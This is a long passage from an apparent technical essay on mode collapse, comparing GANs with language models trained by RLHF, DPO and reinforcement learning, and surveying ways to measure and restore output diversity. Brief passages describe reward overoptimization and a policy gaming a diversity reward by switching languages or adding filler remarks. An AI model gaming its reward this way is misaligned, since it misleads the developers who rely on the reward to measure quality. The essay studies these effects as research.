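Small differences in reward have a large effect at low β, so their source matters. Some reflect real differences in quality, while others reflect people's preference for familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They give the example of a model that tells the same joke about a mugging all five times it is asked for a joke about coffee.

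Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability that a language model without preference training gave to the text. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful, with an estimated weight on typicality, α, of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one such model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and some of the more typical ones may simply have been clearer.

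A reward model that learns this preference returns r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y), where r_true is the answer's real value. Putting that into the formula for the best policy gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

The reference policy now appears raised to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the model tells the first twice as often as the second. Without the bias, training would leave them at 67% and 33%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05 the power is 5, so the ratio grows from 2 to 2⁵ = 32, and the split becomes 97% to 3%. (The estimates from HelpSteer use a different scale for rewards and probabilities, so they can't be inserted here directly.)

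Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences includes their preference for conventional answers.

Reward models may also score answers differently when people see no difference in quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared them with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges. The scores agreed less well with the average human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. The first result is partly expected, because any scorer will correlate less with human ratings once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed. But the policy still trains on the remaining differences in score, whether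 or not they reflect differences in quality.

### Overoptimization is a different problem

In 2022, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, the debate proposal's co-author Paul Christiano, and the pseudonymous writer gwern argued online about whether lessons from GANs apply to AIs that supervise other AIs. Barak and Christiano expected developers to build many AI systems that check each other's work. Barak wrote that systems trained jointly, like the two networks in a GAN, could settle into a bad equilibrium, but he considered this danger well understood.

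Christiano disagreed, expecting collapse among AI supervisors to work very differently from collapse in GANs. He thought it would depend on how developers divided up the work and how well people could evaluate one AI after another had questioned and tested it. He added that researchers didn't understand the problem very well even in GANs, and that he would not want human survival to depend on their fixing it. Barak then clarified that he meant people understood that the problem existed, not that they knew how to solve it. gwern questioned whether large GANs still had the problem.

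Barak's main example was overoptimization. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 against a reward model, human ratings of its answers first rose with the reward, but with too much training they fell while the reward kept rising. A co-author of a study on this effect said in the discussion that the study's reward model had learned only from the original policy's answers, whereas a GAN discriminator keeps training on new data, so regular retraining should reduce overoptimization. The co-author added that GAN mode collapse seemed largely unrelated to overoptimization.

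The formula for π\* supports the second distinction. Overoptimization happens when the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, so it requires wrong scores. A person who reads those answers can see that they are bad. Variety can disappear even when every score is right, and then each answer reads well on its own. A more accurate reward model would therefore fix overoptimization but could fail to restore variety. The two problems often occur together because a low β lets the policy move far from the reference policy, which can both lead it to overrated answers and narrow the range of answers it gives.

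Christiano's caution also applies to standard RLHF. There, the fixed reward model rules out forgetting and cycling, but the training objective itself reduces variety in a way that GAN training does not.

### How much variety do models lose?

In an early measurement from 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

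Newer studies compare the versions of a model that its developers released after successive stages of training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on ranked pairs of answers and has the same optimum π\*, but doesn't need a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning, often with rewards from a program that checks the answer.

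In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through these stages. They sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and measured how well a language model could predict one answer given the other nine. By this measure, the answers became less varied at every stage.

Karouzos and colleagues did a larger study with Olmo 3, whose developers had trained several versions from the same starting model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarizing, mathematics, programming and story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how this variety changed, in percentage points, with the starting model's variety set to 100%.

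| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no critic. The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models, and afterwards had so little variety left that DPO could remove hardly any more. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety, but DPO then removed over a third of what remained. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, although it removed 37 points on one set of school mathematics problems in the Instruct version. In these runs, it used no KL penalty and no learned reward model.

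A finding that chatbots vary less than the models they were built from doesn't show that a reward model caused the change. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. But the same paper cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In one test after preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of questions. The stage that reduces variety evidently differs between models.

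GX-Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the chatbot Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model. With a standard algorithm, the average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of variety in meaning fell about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193, and the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The loss of variety was much milder than the theory allows, possibly because the formula for π\* describes the end of perfect training and developers usually stop long before that.

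Models can lose much of their variety on particular requests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls when asked to choose at random among equally likely ones. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that collapse is not inevitable, and that some models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate.

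### Do different models give the same answers?

If every model lost different answers, people could recover the variety by using several models. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models sometimes wrote identical sentences.

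Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated texts are the wrong comparison, because answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs also exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

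In a repeat of the metaphor request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers called time a river. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver, a train and a glacier. One metaphor therefore dominated, but the models had not dropped the alternatives entirely, and a different prompt made the answers more varied.

Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so neither can show whether reward models caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes.

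### When is it good to lose variety?

When a model gives fewer wrong answers, its answers also become less varied, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues excluded it by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, although the correct programs were still more alike in structure. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did.

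Developers may prefer a policy that gives only a few of the possible correct answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions of the KL penalty on mathematics problems and got better results with the reverse version, probably because the forward version kept the answers more random than was useful. A person who needs one solution to an equation loses little if the model always uses the same method.

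The harm appears when someone asks a model the same question many times. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to succeed on a single try but less likely to succeed at least once in many tries. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the accuracy of Olmo 3's starting model on school mathematics by 24 points. The Think version, which was already right 93% of the time, gained only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every version less accurate because the models had often settled on the misconception.

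The trade-off is harder for stories. Another language model judged the finished versions of Olmo 3 to have written a better story than the starting model more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The Think version also lost 78% of its variety on questions about values on which people reasonably disagree. Karouzos and colleagues could measure how far the answers had converged but could not identify which views were missing.

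## Which tests reveal dropped modes in GANs, and do they work on language models?

Each output of a collapsed model can be good, so a test for dropped modes has to examine many outputs together. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that an AI judge can reveal part of a language model's collapse only if it is asked to assess variety. GAN researchers developed several tests for whole sets of images, and most have counterparts for text. The tests differ mainly in whether they need real data for comparison.

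### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimates how many different images a GAN can make by looking for duplicates in batches of its output. The test is based on the "birthday paradox" that, in a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, although there are 365 possible birthdays. If a generator makes N images equally often, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with probability about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). This reaches one half when s is about 1.2√N, so frequent duplicates in batches of s images suggest that the generator makes roughly s² different images.

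The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates. (Two generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so near-duplicates count.)
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which about half of them contain a duplicate.

Arora and Zhang ran it on GANs trained with CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, a standard design at the time, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This implies that DCGAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set had. ALI, a GAN that also learns to turn images back into noise, needed batches of 1,000 to reach the same rate, which implies about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph,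 so the generators had not simply memorized the data.

They also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. The growth fits the small-support theorem, although they called the experiment crude.

The test can badly underestimate the number of distinct images when one image is very common. Suppose a generator makes one face 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, so the test would give an estimate of only about 400 faces. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training.

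A more serious limitation for finding dropped modes is that duplicates don't show what is missing. A generator that never drew a 7 but drew the other nine digits with great variety would pass.

For a language model, the tester samples many answers to the same request and counts how many pairs match. If q_c is the share of answers of kind c, two random answers match with probability

C = Σ q_c²

The standard way to estimate C, the chance that two answers are of the same kind, is to divide the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) analyses this estimate. The inverse, 1/C, is an effective number of kinds. Ten equally common kinds give 10, while one kind with 91% of the answers and nine with 1% each give 1.2. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) applies this measure to the openings of texts that a language model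 writes when given the same prompt repeatedly.

Deciding when two texts match is difficult. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, repeated 64 texts many times and added a different number to the end of each copy. The rate of exact duplicates fell to zero, although the collection still contained only 64 different texts apart from the numbers. Looser measures of similarity can count different texts as matches, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that different answers to the same request resemble each other anyway.

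Counting smaller units avoids some of this. In a word-association task, *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found that 25.5% of the text models produced came from each model's ten most frequent words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families tested. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that the models relied heavily on a few stock words, opening phrases and rhymes. But every model also had a long tail of rarer choices, so the models overused some modes without dropping the rest. Measures of self-similarity can hide this tail.

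Repeats can also help estimate how much a sample has missed. Ecologists use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the idea to the meanings of a model's answers. If 8 of 100 answers have a meaning that appears only once, the chance that the next answer has a new meaning is about 8%. This figure can also be used to estimate the total number of meanings, but that estimate is undefined when all the answers differ in meaning, so a very varied model needs larger samples. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much knowledge a model has not yet shown. Both methods estimate what the model would eventually produce, so neither can detect an answer that people would give but the model never will.

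### Comparing how often things appear

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared a generator's images with real ones, object by object, to find out what the generator leaves out. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They ran it on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and compared the average area each class covered. As a check, they compared two random sets of 10,000 real images, which differed only slightly.

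A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Among three GANs trained on bedrooms, the weakest made too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, the best of the three, made the right amount of those objects but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Low totals could mean that the generator draws people so badly that the network doesn't recognize them. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest images the GAN could make. Searching through the whole generator was too hard, so they searched only its later layers:

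1. They trained a second network to estimate which noise input would produce a given photograph.
2. They ran that noise through the early layers to get a starting point.
3. They adjusted the output of the early layers until the later layers produced the closest possible match to the photograph.

The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can make, and possibly more. If they can't reproduce a fence, the generator can't either, provided the search works well. Bau and colleagues tested the search on images from the GAN itself and recovered them almost perfectly. A successful reconstruction is weaker evidence that the generator can make an image, because the later layers might need an input that the early layers never produce.

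The reconstructions omitted people and fences instead of distorting them, and the rest of the scene looked complete. Nothing in a single such picture would lead a discriminator to reject it, since many real photographs of churches contain no people.

*Argument Collapse* (2026), by Kim, Chang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for text. The reference set was 1,039 essays people wrote for 195 New York Times debates. Five language models answered the same questions, and an AI judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments overlapped. The judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on whether two arguments substantially overlapped.

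When each model was represented by its typical answer, only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers' arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene in moderation, but only two of the nine human writers did.

A model's typical answers are a narrow sample of what it can write, so Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. Each model then covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but 67.8% of those made by only one person. Rare arguments were missing most often, as rare modes are in GANs.

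These percentages depend on the reference set. The newspaper had invited the writers, perhaps partly because they disagreed, so their essays may be more varied than essays by people chosen at random. The reference set was also incomplete. Between 40% and 52% of the arguments in the models' varied essays matched no human essay, and some of these may be good arguments that none of the few invited writers made.

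The same method could work for other content. For example, a developer could compare how often a chatbot and pharmacists mention interactions with alcohol when they answer questions about a medicine.

Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators, including reward models and AI judges, pairs of essays in which one made a common argument and the other a unique one. All six preferred the essay with the common argument more often, though one evaluator's preference was not statistically significant for human essays.

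### Can a language model reproduce a real answer?

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that resembles reconstruction. They gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and short biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. Among essays that shared a main argument, only 18.4% of a model's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human ones, even though the model had a different writer to imitate each time. This is weaker evidence than Bau and colleagues had, because a model that fails to produce a reason after one prompt might produce it after another.

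Language models allow a more direct test than GANs do, because an ordinary language model assigns a probability to any text, while a GAN gives none for an image. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write a given human answer. Very low probabilities for a whole class of human answers would indicate a dropped mode.

The settings used to produce text also affect which answers appear, so Jiang, Chen and colleagues distinguish a model's own distribution from the distribution of its actual output. Developers often lower a setting called "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model gives two possible first words probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 98.8% and 1.2%, so users rarely see answers that begin with the second word.

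### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

The object counts work only for kinds of content named in advance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues avoided this limit by measuring recall in a feature space, where a trained network turns each image into a list of numbers and similar images lie close together. They drew a sphere around each of 50,000 generated images, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is calculated the same way, with real and generated images swapped.

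On BigGAN, which makes images of 1,000 kinds of object, the test found very low recall for lemons and broccoli, so BigGAN had missed much of the variety within those classes. Both classes still did quite well on the most widely used overall score.

However, a generated image far from all the others gets a very large sphere, which may contain many real images that the generator can't make. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme example of a generator that makes only the two training images that are farthest apart. Each image's sphere reaches the other image, so together the spheres contain the entire training set, and the generator gets perfect precision and recall.

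*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) also found that the measures can fail to score two identical distributions as a match, and proposed density and coverage as replacements. But *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures, including density and coverage, on artificial data with known faults. One check removed nine of ten modes, either one at a time or by gradually shrinking all nine. Every measure failed many of the checks.

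*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) adapts precision and recall to text and confirms that fine-tuning for chat raises quality but reduces diversity. A related score, MAUVE, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones and is close to 1 when the two are similar. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested MAUVE on faulty collections of 512 texts they built from real web pages. They compared it with two common scores: perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model, and entropy, which is higher when each text uses more varied words.

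| Collection of 512 texts | Perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different real texts | 26.0 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| One text, 512 times | 2.5 | 4.42 | 0.004 |
| 64 texts, 8 times each | 25.7 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
| 256 texts, twice each | 25.9 | 4.27 | 0.887 |
| The most predictable quarter of a larger set | 13.4 | 4.18 | 0.934 |
| Real texts with doubled spaces | 14.3 | 3.19 | 0.073 |

512 copies of one carefully chosen text scored better than real text on the two common measures. MAUVE detected this collapse easily. But leaving out the least predictable three quarters of the texts lowered the MAUVE score only slightly, and doubling spaces lowered it almost as much as limiting the collection to 64 distinct texts. A MAUVE score therefore doesn't prove whether modes are missing.

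Small modes are especially hard to detect with an overall score. Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed a new score that measures how far apart two collections are in a feature space. If a model leaves out a mode that makes up a fraction ε of real text, the score rises by at most 2ε². For a mode of 1%, the maximum rise is 0.0002, about a hundredth of the 0.017 they measured for an ordinary language model. They therefore recommend choosing important subgroups in advance and reporting how often each one appears, including those that never appear.

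### Counting known modes

When researchers know every mode in advance, they can count how many a model produces, as Metz and colleagues did with their dataset of 1,000 three-digit combinations. An equivalent test for language models would use a problem with many correct solutions and a program that can tell the solutions apart.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built such a benchmark, called ModeBench. It has five types of problem, including colouring the points of a graph, writing short Python programs and choosing ingredients under constraints. For each answer, a program checks whether it is correct and identifies which solution it is.

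They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to solve problems of each type 512 times. The table shows the range of results across three levels of difficulty for three types of problem.

| Problem type | Known solutions per problem, on average | Solutions found in 512 tries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 222 to 355 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| Choosing ingredients | 16 to 17 | 4.9 to 6.9 |
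| Algebra | at least 5 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

A solution that never appears in 512 tries probably has less than a 0.6% chance of appearing in any one try, so a user who asks a few times will almost certainly not see it. Across seven leading models, the effective number of solutions was between 1.17 and 1.47. Some models favored different solutions from others, since four answers from each of two models included more different solutions, on average, than eight answers from one.

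d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning caused the narrowing. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five types of problem, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, the number was as low as 22. The reward came from a program that accepted every correct solution, so a faulty critic can't explain the loss.

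The counts depend on how the problem is worded and how a mode is defined. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of steps from the algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more distinct solution per problem in eight correct answers. In some Python problems, they first counted a number's paired divisors, such as 3 and 4 for 12, as different solutions, and one training method produced 0.42 more solutions per problem than another. The difference disappeared when they counted each pair as one solution.

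### Training a classifier on generated data

Another way to test coverage is to train a classifier on generated images, measure its accuracy on real ones, and compare that with the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images. If a generator never makes a 7, a classifier trained on its digits will get every real 7 wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 90%. The errors show which class is affected, but someone still has to check whether the generator left it out or drew it badly, because poor images can lower accuracy too.

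For text, a company could train a classifier to sort customer complaints by type, using only complaints generated by a language model, then test it on real complaints. If the errors were concentrated in one type, that would suggest that the language model rarely generates complaints of that type.

ModeBench also tests whether missing solutions matter in practice. d'Aliberti and colleagues took several of a model's correct answers, withdrew an option that some of them used, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any answer still worked. In graph colouring, a model trained to retain several solutions still had a working answer about 20 percentage points more often than one trained in the usual way. In algebra, there was almost no difference.

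### Which tests need a reference?

| Test | What it compares outputs with | Can it show what is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and repeat rates | Each other | No |
| Frequencies of objects or arguments | Real examples | Yes, for kinds that someone has labelled |
| Reconstruction, or the probability of real answers | Real examples | Yes, one example at a time |
| Nearest-neighbour recall | Real examples | Only if someone inspects the examples not covered |
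| Counting known modes | A list of modes | Yes |
| Training a classifier | Labelled real examples | Yes, by class |

Tests that can show what is missing need real examples or a list of modes, and people who oversee language models often have neither. GAN researchers can always use the training data as a reference, but nobody has a representative collection of good answers to every question a chatbot might receive. For new research questions, there may be no good answers yet.

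Overseers can count repeats almost anywhere, because they need only a rule for when two answers match. But counting repeats would not reveal the missing notes in the interpreter example, since the notes the scribe does write all differ. Overseers may often have a partial reference, such as the list of appointments in that example, a log of requests or a list of topics that answers should cover. These can reveal a gap even though they contain no examples of good answers.

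Developers can also use an earlier version of the same model as a reference. They can sample answers before and after training and look for kinds of answers that have become rare, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did with solutions. This comparison can show what the training removed, but it can't reveal answers that the earlier version never gave either.

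## Which changes made GANs cover more modes, and what are their counterparts for language models?

Most of the repairs that made GANs cover more modes need real examples, as do most tests that can show what a model leaves out. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Manisha and Gujar, 2018) sorts proposed repairs by whether they change the loss, the networks or the optimizer. For a comparison with language models, the new information each repair brings into training matters more, because the people who train a chatbot may not have it.

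### Judging several samples together

A discriminator that scores images separately can't detect repetition, so Salimans and colleagues let it compare the images in a batch. Their method, minibatch discrimination, measures how close each image is to the others and adds the result to that image's features. The discriminator still classifies one image at a time, but it can learn that generated images lie unusually close together.

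*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives a small pack of images, all real or all generated, and classifies the pack as a whole.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Take two generators that draw perfect digits. Generator A never draws a 7 and draws the other nine digits equally often. Generator B draws all ten, but five with a probability of 8% each and the other five 12% each. The table shows how often an ideal discriminator would correctly classify a pack as real or generated if half the packs were real.

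| Images in a pack | Generator A (no 7s) | Generator B (uneven) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 78.5% | 61.5% |

With single images, the two generators are equally easy to detect. In larger packs, generator A becomes much easier to detect, because real packs often contain a 7 and A's packs never do. The discriminator errs only on real packs without a 7, so for packs of m images it is right with probability 1 − 0.9^m/2. Lin and colleagues proved that, among all generators that are equally easy to detect from single images, none becomes easier to detect faster than A as packs grow. Packing therefore penalizes a dropped mode more than a mild imbalance.

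Generator A still can't learn how to draw a 7 from the larger penalty, because an ideal discriminator gives all of A's packs the same score (0.45 for packs of two). Packing probably helps mainly earlier in training, when packs contain near-copies and the discriminator can learn to score such packs lower.

Packing produced large gains in practice. On the 1,000 combinations of three digits, Lin and colleagues' ordinary GAN covered 79 on average, and the same GAN with packs of two covered all 1,000 in every run. They also repeated the search for duplicate faces with discriminators of four sizes. Depending on the size, 42% to 100% of batches of 1,024 faces from the ordinary GAN contained a near-duplicate, compared with 0% to 33% with packing. Minibatch discrimination was less reliable. It covered only about 25 combinations in the digit test, and its discriminator had 48 million parameters instead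 of 4.3 million.

### Rewarding groups of answers

The counterpart for language models is a reward that depends on the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed one called Darling, which works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each.
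2. A trained classifier decides, for each pair of answers, whether they mean the same thing.
3. Each answer's variety score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two score 2/3 and the others score 1.
4. The answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its variety score, so an unusual but bad answer earns little.

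The table compares two Llama chatbots before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning for quality, and after Darling. The win rate comes from an AI judge, and the last column counts the distinct meanings among several answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
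| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling improved both measures, but the variety result is partly circular because the classifier that supplied the reward and the one that counted different answers learned from the same human labels. The results on competition mathematics avoid this problem because a program checked the answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, Darling raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 tries by 7.6 and 10.2 percentage points for two model sizes. Accuracy on a single try also rose, by 3.5 and 1.9 points.

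These gains depend on a good measure of difference. Li and colleagues tried replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy often raised this count by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its single-try accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

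Unlike most group rewards, packing can penalize too much variety as well as too little, because the discriminator also receives packs of real images and can learn from them how varied a pack should be. Darling's variety score only rewards difference, even on prompts that most people would answer the same way. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to sample from distributions they can describe, reports that rewarding diversity without reference to the target distribution made sampling worse than no training.

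*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a policy can earn a pure diversity reward with irrelevant, malformed or wordy answers. Its method rewards variety only among answers above a quality threshold. It also measures each answer's distance from the most similar alternative, so that a single outlier can't make a group of near-copies look varied.

Developers can reward coverage directly when they know all the correct answers. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict the diagnoses a patient will receive at the next visit. Each attempt ends in one diagnosis, and attempts that reach the same correct diagnosis split the credit for it. The total reward therefore rises only when an attempt reaches a correct diagnosis that the others missed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model list several answers in one output and rewards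 it for the number that are correct. If the list has room for every correct answer, the model gets the most reward by including them all.

Methods also differ in how they divide the credit. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every answer in a set an equal share of the set's reward, so a repeated answer in a varied set gains as much as an unusual one. It takes many sets for training to favour the answers that raise the reward. *SetPO* (2026) instead gives each answer extra credit for what it adds to the group's variety.

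None of these group rewards can help an answer that never appears in a group. Suppose the policy that writes free verse once in 10,000 tries is trained in groups of 16, and the classifier treats all its rhymed poems as alike. In a group with one free-verse poem, that poem's variety score is 1 and each rhymed poem's is 1/15, so free verse of equal quality earns 15 times the reward. But about 624 of every 625 groups contain no free verse, and every poem in those groups scores 0 for variety. Group rewards should therefore be better at preventing a loss of variety than at reversing one.

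### Starting from real data

Ordinary generator updates start from random noise and reach a missing mode only by chance. Che and colleagues added updates that start from real images. They trained a third network, an encoder, to turn a real image into a noise input from which the generator could rebuild it. The generator's loss included the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and a term that rewarded rebuilt images the discriminator rated as real. If the generator never makes 7s, each 7 in the training data produces a large error, and the gradient of that error moves the output closer to a 7.

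Che and colleagues tested this on images of three-digit numbers, some much rarer than others. In four versions of the test, an ordinary GAN missed between 89 and 205 of the 1,000 numbers on average, and the modified GAN missed between 32 and 72. On photographs of faces, a separate discriminator flagged 5,463 held-back images as belonging to modes that the ordinary GAN had missed, compared with 754 for the modified one. When they added more noise to that discriminator's inputs, the counts fell to 590 and 42. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but the modified GAN did much better both times.

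Li and Malik wanted to return to maximum likelihood, the older method of training a model to make the real examples as probable as possible. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its examples, so one example with a probability near zero brings the whole product near zero. A model trained this way effectively can't drop a mode. A GAN generator doesn't provide these probabilities, so they proposed a substitute called implicit maximum likelihood estimation. For each real image, training finds the nearest image in a batch of generated ones and moves it closer, so that every real image ends up with a generated one nearby.

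The drawback is that samples can be less realistic. As Manisha and Gujar explain, maximum likelihood penalizes unrealistic samples only lightly, and older image models trained this way produced blurry pictures.

Adding an encoder is not enough by itself. ALI also has one, but its discriminator classifies each image together with a noise input, and its loss doesn't directly measure how well the generator rebuilds a real image. In Lin and colleagues' test with 25 clusters of points, ALI covered 24 and an ordinary GAN covered 17. But on the three-digit combinations, they cite results in which ALI covered only 16 modes and an ordinary GAN covered 99.

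Language models start out with maximum likelihood, since both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of existing text. The counterpart to these repairs is to keep such a loss on reference answers during reinforcement learning. Its advantage is easy to calculate if the policy chooses a poem's form in a single step and picks free verse with probability p. The network gives each form a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. For a small increase in the raw score of free verse, the rates of change are

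- p × (r_free − r_avg) for the average reward, where r_free is the reward for free verse and r_avg is the policy's average reward;
- 1 − p for the log-likelihood of a free-verse reference poem.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and free verse scores one point above average, these are 0.0001 and 0.9999. The likelihood loss pushes the policy toward free verse about 10,000 times harder, and it does so even if the policy hasn't written any.

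*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* uses this combination. It supplements the group reward with a loss that raises the probability of the correct diagnoses, including those that no attempt in the group reached. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had already mixed ordinary text prediction into reinforcement learning, but they did so to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tests.

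A likelihood loss protects only the kinds of answers that the references contain. If the references are narrow, it can reduce variety, as supervised fine-tuning did in the Think version of Olmo 3. Few chatbot requests come with a complete list of good answers, whereas medical records list every diagnosis a patient received at a visit.

### Comparing generated samples with real ones

Another repair changes what the discriminator has to decide. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, trained it to estimate whether a real image is more realistic than a generated one, instead of judging each image alone. If s is the discriminator's raw score for an image, a common version of this loss is

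log(1 + exp(s(generated) − s(real))).

The discriminator lowers the loss by scoring the real image above the generated one, and the generator learns to reverse that order.

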